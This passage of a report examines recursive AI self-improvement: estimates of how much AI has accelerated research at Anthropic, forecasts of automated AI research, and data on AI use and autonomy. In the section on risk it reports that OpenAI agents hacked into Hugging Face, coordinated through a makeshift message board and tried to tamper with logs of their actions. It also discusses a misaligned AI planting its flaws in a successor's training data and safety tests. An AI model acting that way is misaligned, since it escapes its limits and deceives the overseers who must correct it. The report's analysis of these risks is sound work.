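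Training time limits how fast the loop can run, even inside an AI company. Training a frontier model can take three months or more, which is longer than the fifth doubling takes in the r = 1.2 case. Developers could avoid some of the delay by repeatedly improving one model instead of starting again, or by making training faster, but nobody knows how much time these methods can save.

New chips take longer still, because factories take years to build and equip. Better AI can help design chips and earn the money to buy them, so a slower hardware loop could continue after the software loop stalls. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical result that automating hardware and software research together could cause an explosion even if some tasks resist automation, provided automation advances fast enough.

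### How RSI could increase risk without an explosion

Even a temporary burst would leave less time to respond to new dangers. If progress became ten times as fast, a safety rule that took a year to write would take effect after ten years' worth of progress at today's pace. Some defences also can't speed up as much as the threats. AI might help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make a vaccine and give it to each patient. Ord adds that if each new model is a much larger jump than the last, society loses the chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful ones.

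If AI research were automated, fewer people would understand how the newest systems work. Researchers who stop designing experiments have fewer chances to notice a problem and may lose the skill to fix it. CSET expects automated research to produce fewer results that people can follow and to leave less time to review them. Weaker oversight could also make it easier for AI systems to act outside their intended limits, as OpenAI's agents did when they hacked into Hugging Face. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 agents to work in isolation, but the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

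An AI that writes its successor's training data and safety tests could also pass on its own flaws, by reproducing them in the data and overlooking them in the tests. A misaligned AI might do this deliberately. No one has shown a frontier model doing so, but today's models are not reliable enough for us to dismiss the concern. Olson (2026) reported in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most of these incidents are not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

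Faster progress could give whoever was ahead a much larger lead. At ten times today's pace, a company six months ahead would be ahead by the equivalent of five years of current progress. Chan and colleagues worry that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, or that a few people with private access to the best systems could overpower the institutions meant to restrain them.

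Faster research could also improve safety if companies assigned enough of their automated researchers to it. In computer security, for instance, AI could speed up both attacks and defences. AI may also surpass people in mathematics or programming long before it surpasses them in general, which would give society more time to adapt. The total effect of RSI on risk is therefore uncertain, but people would still have to make more decisions in less time and with a weaker understanding of the technology.

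### What AI researchers disagree about

Many AI researchers take this kind of amplification seriously, including some who doubt that an explosion will happen. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier developers, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks.

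The most common reason for concern, raised in 18 interviews, was that self-improving AI would make other risks worse. "It just speeds up other threat models," one participant said. In 17 interviews, participants raised the fear that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it, and in six they raised the concentration of power.

Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Computing power was the most common constraint, mentioned in 11 interviews, followed by data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce plenty of both.

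Staff at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company staff have watched closely as AI overcame supposed limits, and have seen internal models that academics have not. But people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, which also have a financial reason to exaggerate. Academics face the opposite pressures, and one PhD student said that raising the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

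Participants also disagreed about secrecy and regulation. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on whether companies would release models that could do AI research, half expected companies to keep them internal and a fifth expected a public release. The paper's abstract gives a higher share, 17 of 25, who expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve such models for their own use. Participants were split over "red lines", thresholds that would trigger a strong response from governments or developers, but almost all favoured more transparency.

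These numbers can't show what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and most didn't take part. They found participants through papers on RSI and personal contacts, which favored people interested in the subject. The interviews also took place before the rapid automation of 2026. They are more useful for understanding why researchers disagree than for measuring how much.

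CSET found a similar split at a workshop in July 2025, which brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and worth preparing for, but they disagreed about how likely it was. CSET described four ways that automation could go:

- Explosion: AI does more and more of the research, overcomes each obstacle and speeds up without limit.
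- Fizzle: AI does more and more of the research, but the results are too small to keep progress accelerating.
- Amdahl's law: AI speeds up some tasks, but the ones it can't do hold back the whole process. The name comes from a rule about computer performance.
- Expanding pie: progress may be very fast, but it keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

New evidence may not change people's minds, because each side can explain away results that seem to contradict it. At the time of the workshop, for example, AI models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. A sceptic could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expected rapid progress could blame poor software tools and predict that better ones would soon fix the problem. Similarly, rapid automation of programming could mean that AI will soon take over the rest of AI research, or that programming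 was unusually easy to automate because computers can check the results.

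## How much has AI sped up AI research?

In the best outside estimate, an assessment of Anthropic, METR estimates that by October 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as in 2024 and most of 2025, and that AI was responsible for most of the increase. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate applies to tasks with clear instructions and results that a computer can grade. AI is weaker at research that depends on judgement, which makes it harder to predict when AI could do all of the research.

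### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR investigated whether Anthropic's progress had sped up and, if so, how much of the change was due to AI. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks. They interviewed Anthropic employees in about fifteen sessions and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

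The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which lets researchers compare a 2024 model with a 2026 one even if the older model would fail most of the newer tests. METR dated each unreleased model by the day most Anthropic employees could start using it, so it could include models the company never sold.

AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, one year of progress at Anthropic equals about two years at the earlier rate.

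The real uncertainty is wider than the interval. As Brinsa explains, the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and leaves out METR's choice of which models to include. The result also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed. When a model goes from 90% to 95% on a benchmark, it has improved a little if the remaining questions are only slightly harder than the rest, but a lot if they are much harder. This problem gets worse as models approach full marks, and they are already close on many of Anthropic's benchmarks. When METR varied its assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

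When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR gave two possible reasons. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, so comparing them could understate its real progress.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an earlier essay about Claude Mythos Preview, raised the opposite suspicion, that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for the benchmarks it uses internally, which would inflate its scores. It also suggested that Mythos Preview might simply be a larger model, in which case the jump in its score would be temporary. METR's evidence weakens this second explanation, because the faster trend continued in newer unreleased models and METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

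Most of the METR team settled on a speed-up of about two times after weighing the index together with evidence that Anthropic later redacted. This was more than many specialists had expected. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

### How much of the increase is due to AI?

METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration in October 2026, "perhaps" about 80%. It was much less sure of this than of the acceleration itself, and thought that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to set up, but that with AI they could try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

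METR reported that AI couldn't yet independently make highly significant contributions to the central parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) highlights METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that 80% is too high. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power that Anthropic uses to train its models, but the company also needs computing power for research experiments. A company whose researchers suddenly produce many more ideas has a strong reason to buy more chips to test them. Tadepalli uses a model by Greenblatt in which

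software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If labour and research compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. As a rough illustration, 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half after accounting for the extra chips.

Part of this dispute is about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought the chips only because AI had made its researchers so productive, someone could reasonably credit AI with the whole gain. But separating AI's contribution from that of the extra chips matters for predicting an intelligence explosion, because chips take far longer to add than AI researchers. If much of the speed-up needed extra chips, a chip shortage would slow the explosion, and limiting research compute would be an effective way to regulate it.

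### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more, because their labour is only one of the inputs. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that the speed-up in labour is about tenfold. The estimate takes three steps:

1. A model's capability depends on how much computing power goes into training it and how efficiently the software uses that power. Training compute has kept growing at about its old rate, so software has to supply the whole acceleration. Cotra thinks software must be improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, and uses a wider range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.
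2. Better software comes from researchers' labour and from computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that they matter equally and combine in a simple "Cobb-Douglas" formula, in which progress is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of research compute. If AI speeds up only the labour, the labour has to increase by the square of the software speed-up, which means 4 to 9 times.
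3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. AI's boost to labour therefore has to keep growing just to hold progress at the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra puts the necessary boost at about ten.

If growth in training compute supplied half of earlier AI progress and software supplied the other half, doubling the overall pace without faster growth in compute would require software progress to triple, from 0.5 to 1.5 times the old overall pace. If compute supplied only a third, software would have to improve 2.5 times as fast as before.

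Cotra calls the final figure very uncertain. Much of the uncertainty comes from METR's estimate, because squaring it magnifies any error. The table applies the first two steps to other values for the overall pace, assuming that compute supplied between a third and a half of earlier progress and that AI labour caused the whole increase.

| Overall pace | Software pace needed | Labour speed-up needed |
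|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.45 to 1.6 times | 2.1 to 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.6 to 1.8 times | 2.6 to 3.2 times |
| 2 times | 2.5 to 3 times | 6.3 to 9 times |
| 3 times | 4 to 5 times | 16 to 25 times |

The second step is open to Tadepalli's objection. If Anthropic's research compute had risen above its old trend in proportion to its labour, squaring would be unnecessary, and a speed-up of two or three times would be enough.

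The square-root formula also assumes that labour and computing power substitute for each other fairly well. If the elasticity of substitution were only 0.5, no amount of extra labour could more than double the pace of software research, so labour alone couldn't produce the 2.5-fold increase that Cotra's argument requires. Either the two inputs substitute for each other better than that, or Anthropic's research compute has grown faster too, or the acceleration is smaller than METR thinks.

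A tenfold speed-up in labour would achieve much more than hiring ten times as many staff, because extra staff get in one another's way and duplicate one another's work. Cotra compares the speed-up to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day that passes outside. Redwood Research used a similar definition in an essay earlier in 2026, asking whether AI helped Anthropic as much as if its technical employees could do four hours' work in every hour. Redwood considered even that fourfold speed-up very unlikely at the time.

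### Can researchers tell how much AI helps them?

Cotra's figure is close to what Anthropic employees reported. In informal emoji polls on Slack in October, their average estimate was that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Employees may also have been thinking of the tasks that AI does best. And setting up an experiment in an hour instead of a day doesn't shorten the training run that follows.

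Developers can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up. In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced developers to complete 246 tasks on open-source software they knew well, and allowed AI on about half of them. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved so much since then that the trial is now only of historical interest as a measure of AI. Newer data from METR (2026) pointed towards a speed-up, but its size was hard to measure because many developers had become unwilling to work without AI. The trial remains a good reason to doubt self-reports. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's staff survey of February 2026 partly because of its earlier research on how badly people answer such questions.

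### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

Counting output avoids this problem but can overstate the gain. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were contributing eight times as many lines of code a day as in earlier years. Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity, not quality. Tom's Hardware reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its software. That share could reach 100% without faster progress if people spent the time they saved on checking the code.

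Anthropic also reported that Claude succeeded 76% of the time on the hardest and least clearly specified coding problems in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The company also tests how much each new model can speed up a piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. This is a large improvement in an ability that matters for AI research, but it doesn't mean that Anthropic can train a model 52 times as fast. Engineers have already optimised much of the code they use for real training runs, and the test covers only one part of the job.

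These figures appeared days after Anthropic filed to go public, when impressive progress would have appealed to investors. Anthropic later disclosed in its share-offering documents, more as a warning, that it might soon meet its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. According to Cotra, meeting the threshold requires overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI automating the work.

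Cotra reads METR's results as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. That is plausible but not certain, because METR's comparison and the threshold use different baselines. METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been an unusually slow period for Anthropic. The speed-up could be less than twofold when measured against the company's fastest sustained pace before AI helped much.

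In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" by that month. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers were using agents throughout the day, often several at once, and writing more code and running more experiments. People still set the priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. OpenAI cautioned that overall progress probably wouldn't increase as much as the amount of code and the number of experiments, because research has many other bottlenecks.

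### How long a task can AI finish?

METR's best-known measure of AI ability is the time horizon. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. If a model has a time horizon of two hours, it completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model may finish them in minutes, because the horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people.

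The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. If the horizon kept doubling at that pace for a year, it would become about ten times as long. On coding and optimisation, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

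A 50% success rate is low for work that nobody plans to check, and real projects are less tidy than test tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark-based estimates with data OpenAI and Google have published about their own employees' use of AI. At an 80% success rate, benchmarks implied a time horizon 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed in real work, and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's real-world horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted.

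Naam's comparison is a strong reason not to assume that an AI with a 27-hour horizon can take over three or four days of a researcher's job. Someone would still have to step in often to explain the task, correct the agent or finish the work. The comparison doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, because it uses horizons extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, and employees may give AI different kinds of work from those in METR's tests.

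### Work that needs judgement

The latest METR study also included some tasks that a computer can't easily grade. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models were improving on tasks of this kind too, but from a lower level.

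How developers train models may explain the difference. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in programming and mathematics, but it is harder to use where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them.

METR's estimate for Anthropic has the same limitation, because the public part of the estimate uses benchmark scores for well-specified tasks. Anthropic's models could have improved more or less at research than those scores imply.

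AI can speed up research a lot even if its judgement is weak. A draft below professional standard can save a researcher several hours if its faults are easy to find and fix. An AI that can't choose a good research question can still be very useful for running the experiments that answer it. The failures on METR's judgement tasks are therefore stronger evidence against full automation now than against AI having sped up research led by people.

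### Better ways to measure automation

Benchmarks mostly test programming, and tell us little about what happens inside a company. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, proposed a set of measures that would fill this gap. Some of them track how much work AI does:

- How do researchers divide their time? If AI takes over the experiments, people should spend less time coding and more time checking results.
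- How much of the research budget goes on capital, such as computing power, and how much on people? A rising share for capital could mean that AI is replacing human labour.
- How many researchers does the company employ, and how does it divide its computing power between different uses?
- How do people and AI compare in randomised trials, and how much do staff believe AI helps them?

Other measures concern oversight, meaning whether people understand the research process and exercise informed control over it. A company could record which high-stakes decisions it lets AI make, what permissions AI systems have and how often they subvert the company's controls. It could also recheck old work to count the errors that human reviewers missed. The aim is to learn whether oversight is falling behind the need for it. Automation could widen this gap by producing more work than people can review, or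 narrow it by freeing researchers to review more and by leaving detailed logs of everything an agent did.

No single measure is reliable, but combinations can be informative. If a company used AI for more of its important decisions while reviewers found more defects in AI-generated work, managers would have a clear reason to slow down. Some of the data is commercially sensitive, so the paper suggests that companies report it confidentially to governments, which could publish industry-wide totals.

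Companies have started to collect some of this evidence. METR looked at Anthropic's headcount and AI use, and OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) covers how researchers spend their time and how agent use compares with the cost of human labour. One of the most important open questions is whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research. Chan, Padarath and their co-authors recommend that companies track this, and warn that safety may be harder to accelerate because its progress is harder to measure. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities research. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway, before METR had reached a conclusion.

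### When might AI take over?

Several forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier after METR published its estimate. The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of runaway acceleration in AI research that year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's figures imply a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone, five months ahead of the scenario. Before METR's report, even the group's forecaster who expected the fastest progress gave only a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. The term means, roughly, an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose it. All the group's forecasters now expect one in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

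Even the most aggressive version of the group's own model had put the chance of a 1.7-times speed-up by November at less than 4%, and Lifland and colleagues couldn't establish why it was wrong. They then used the same model for part of the new forecast, keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. Simpler methods gave somewhat later dates. For example, extending the trend in how much researchers say AI helps them puts the arrival of the superhuman researcher in mid-2028. All of these dates could change a lot if METR's next estimate were closer to 1.4.

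People at the frontier companies had already expected AI research to be automated before the end of the decade. In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that there was a more than 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though under human supervision.

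Some researchers have predicted a much longer wait. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Ege Erdil predicted that AI able to fully replace remote workers would arrive around 2045. Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite Erdil's work with Matthew Barnett for the argument that limited computing power could reduce any speedup from automated research. Remote work includes far more than AI research, which partly explains why Erdil's date is later than the other forecasts. His forecast also predates METR's report, so it doesn't account for the evidence from 2026.

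## How widely is AI used, and with what powers?

More than a billion people use AI every week, and about a fifth of American businesses use it. Neither figure measures how much damage a failure could do, which depends more on how heavily people rely on AI and what they let it do without approval. An agent that controls a bank's payments adds to N, the number of high-stakes deployments in the earlier formula, while a billion people asking a chatbot for recipes add almost nothing.

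### How many people use it?

OpenAI said that ChatGPT had reached 1 billion weekly users by July 2026, and Google announced in August that its Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, as 林 reported in *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半* (2026). The two counts aren't comparable, because a monthly count includes people who don't use the app every week. Google's count also excludes the AI Mode in its search engine, which has more than a billion monthly users. OpenAI's Adam Fry told the newsletter Big Technology that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by early November. Adding these totals together would overcount AI users, because many people use several products.

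Microsoft's estimate of AI use covers all generative AI products across 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). It put users at 18.8% of the world's people aged 15 to 64 in the second quarter of 2026, up from 17.8% in the first, according to a September 2026 report by the Thai news agency อินโฟเควสท์. That is about 1 billion people, which roughly matches the companies' own counts. The estimate is neither neutral nor exact, because Microsoft sells AI and relies partly on data from its own products. Use is very uneven, at 64.3% in Singapore, 33.0% in the United States and an average of 16.2% in the Global South, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

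Estimates of AI use in the United States depend on what the survey asks. In February, 51% of American adults said they didn't use chatbots at all, according to Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026). A November study for the CCIA, a lobby group for technology companies, found that 75% had used generative AI at some point, as Wham reported in *New CCIA Study Finds Three in Four Americans Have Used Generative AI* (2026). Some of the difference comes from the nine months between the surveys, and some from the CCIA study counting people who tried a chatbot once and never went back.

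### How much do they rely on it?

Frequent use is the usual proxy for reliance on AI, and it is rising fast. Edelman reports in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled in six months* that the share of American adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August, based on polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos. If those polls were about as large as the October one, which had 2,015 respondents, sampling error would be under two percentage points, far too small to explain the rise.

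The level of daily use is less certain than the trend. Pew's February survey found that 24% of adults used chatbots daily, three times Epoch's figure for March. Pew asked people to describe their habits, while Epoch asked about the previous week, and people may report more use when describing a habit than when counting days. The October poll can't extend the trend because Epoch changed the wording and the top answer is now "5 or more days", according to Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026).

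How often people use AI is also an imperfect measure of how much they rely on it. A company that runs its payroll through an AI once a month relies on it more than someone who chats with one every evening but could stop tomorrow. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports, from the company's own data, that people use ChatGPT for more kinds of task the longer they have it. The range of tasks is a closer measure of reliance, but it doesn't show how often users check the answers.

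Results from surveys of American workplaces seem to differ even more. The Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks, and its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share at 17% to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026. Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* reports Gallup's results from 23,717 employees. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) uses a special supplement to the Census survey, and Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) compares the Census survey with a survey of individuals.

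| What the survey counted | Share | When | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses using AI in any function | 18% | Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| The same, weighted by number of employees | 32% | Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| People using generative AI for work | about 41% | Nov 2025 | Allen |
| Employees using AI at work | 50% | Feb 2026 | Tech Newsday |
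| Employees using AI at work every day | 13% | Feb 2026 | Tech Newsday |

Most of these figures are compatible. In the first row, a shop with five employees counts as much as a supermarket chain, and large firms use AI more. The first two rows together imply that the average business using AI has about twice as many employees as the average business that doesn't.

Older figures for business use are much lower, partly because the Census Bureau asked only about AI in "producing goods or services" until November 2025, when it widened the question to all business functions (Federal Reserve, 2026). A chart that joins figures from before and after the change therefore exaggerates the growth.

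### How many agents are there?

The best available figure for agents is an estimate of how many could run, rather than how many are running. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) started from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the part that limits production of AI chips. They converted the shipments for 2025 to 2027 into a number of chips and multiplied that by the number of agents each chip can run at once, counting one continuously running session as one agent.

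The result, which Stewart (2026) summarises in *The Epoch Brief*, is about 30 to 170 million agents on frontier models, or 1.9 billion on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheap Chinese model. Because agents can work nights and weekends, the frontier agents would supply as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees. An hour of an agent's work may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's.

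Data centres may open late, and there may not be enough customers to fill them. Li and Bye calculate that if only a fifth of this computing power served paying customers at today's prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. Leading developers' revenue would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if it kept growing fivefold a year, which would pay for only 4% to 8% of the capacity at today's prices. Prices are falling quickly, so the same money will buy more agents, but the 1.9 billion figure is not a forecast of how many will be at work.

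Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity to run agents grew much faster than raw computing power, which grew 2.6-fold.

### What may AI do without asking?

Companies rarely publish what their AI systems are allowed to do, and the best evidence comes from software development. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed how people used its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for several hundred sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so many had moved from approving every action to watching and stepping in.

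Anthropic also looked at agents that other companies had built on its models. Software engineering made up almost half of their activity. About 73% of actions seemed to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An AI model made these classifications from limited information, and the data cover one developer's customers nearly a year ago. Even a small percentage can be a large number of actions when agents take millions of them.

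In other parts of companies, claims about AI use go well beyond what has been measured. Microsoft told investors in October that businesses were using agents in core operations and that daily users of its Copilot assistant had grown more than fivefold, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Sees Enterprise AI Adoption Accelerate as Copilot Usage Grows* (2026). A daily user may only be asking for a meeting summary, so the growth doesn't show how many agents can change records or spend money.

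Finance has a better official survey, though it dates from 2024. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that 75% of the British financial firms they surveyed used AI. About 55% of the firms' uses of AI involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Trading algorithms, mostly much simpler programs, have acted without human approval for decades.

Governments mostly measure AI use by counting projects. The US Government Accountability Office found that AI uses at 11 federal agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and generative AI uses rose from 32 to 282. In these totals, a tool that drafts letters counts the same as one that helps decide who gets a benefit.

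Armed forces keep most of their AI use secret. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial AI models to about 3 million staff, but that figure includes everyone with access, whether or not they use it. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and doesn't ban autonomous weapons. The war in Ukraine offers firmer evidence of AI with real power. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that some Ukrainian drones steer themselves to the target after an operator chooses it, so they still work when Russian jamming cuts the radio link. Bondar put their success rate at 70% to 80%, compared with 10% to 20% for drones under manual control.

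Public data on AI use is scarcest for critical infrastructure. Narrow AI systems have run some equipment for years. In 2018, Google let one directly adjust the cooling in its data centres, though human operators could still take over. In December 2025, American, Australian and other security agencies advised operators of industrial equipment not to let language models make safety decisions. The agencies evidently thought some operators might do this, but their advice does not show how many have.

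### What drives the spread?

AI spreads partly because it keeps getting cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score on five benchmarks over time. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

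Prices fell fastest just after a level of performance first appeared, at 66% a quarter, and the rate slowed to 32% two years later. The decline also varied by subject, from 7–10-fold a year on game puzzles to 16–19-fold in mathematics. Roodman and Bye caution that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what customers pay for useful work.

Cheaper AI can encourage companies to give it more freedom as well as more work, partly because people's time doesn't get cheaper too. Suppose a task needs $20 of AI and $80 of a professional's time to check the result. If the price of AI falls 13-fold, the total drops from $100 to about $81.50, a saving of less than a fifth. Almost all the remaining cost is checking, so a manager who wants to save much more has to cut the checking.

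Convenience also contributes to AI's wide use. 林 points out that Google has put Gemini into its search engine, Android phones, the Chrome browser and its office software, so people come across it without downloading anything.

Open-weight models remove another obstacle to adoption, because companies can use them without paying the developer. The Republican House chairs who called Chinese open-weight models a security risk in November 2026 wrote that American companies also liked them because they were high-quality and easy to customise. According to The Record, they named companies including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs warned that removing the models later would take years, and recommended keeping them out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

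The chairs have a political interest in the subject. Their party treats AI as a contest with China, and they also use their report to argue for building up American open models. Their account of who uses the models is more reliable than their judgement of the danger, because others can check it. For example, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said publicly in 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. But a few well-known companies can't show how common the practice is, and neither can revenue. Six leading Chinese developers together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Stewart, but a company that downloads a free model adds nothing to their revenue.

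Open-weight models from any country, not just China, are hard to withdraw. If a developer finds a dangerous flaw in a model that it hosts, it can fix or withdraw the model for every customer at once. If the weights are open, it can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it, and it may not know who has the old one. But having their own copy also protects users if a supplier raises its prices or shuts down.

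### Is AI spreading like a normal technology?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing new methods, building products with those methods, and diffusion. During diffusion, organisations change how they work to use the products. This is slow because people have to learn new skills and rewrite rules and procedures. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners first had to rearrange buildings designed around a central steam engine.

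Narayanan and Kapoor expect the riskiest uses of AI to spread slowest, because mistakes in those uses do more harm and regulators and managers therefore demand better evidence. Their example is a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool missed two thirds of cases when outside researchers tested it. They also warn against relying on headline adoption figures. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

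Several findings from 2026 support them. Microsoft's figure for the share of working-age people worldwide who use AI rose by one percentage point in a quarter, and at that pace it would take nearly eight years to reach half. In late 2025, just over 20% of American businesses expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026, according to a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper described by TechInformed. In a separate survey cited by Tech Newsday, more than 80% of companies using AI had yet to see productivity gains from it.

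The delay is clearest in software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads didn't rise to match. Besides writing the code, someone still has to decide what to build, test it and find people who want it. Even so, 30% more releases is a large change for an established industry.

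Personal use fits the theory less well. ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users less than four years after its launch, and near-daily use in the United States more than doubled between March and August. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the figures for organisations matter more, because individuals can start using a chatbot without reorganising anything. That is reasonable, but some of the harms in question, such as dependence on a chatbot, can result from individual use alone.

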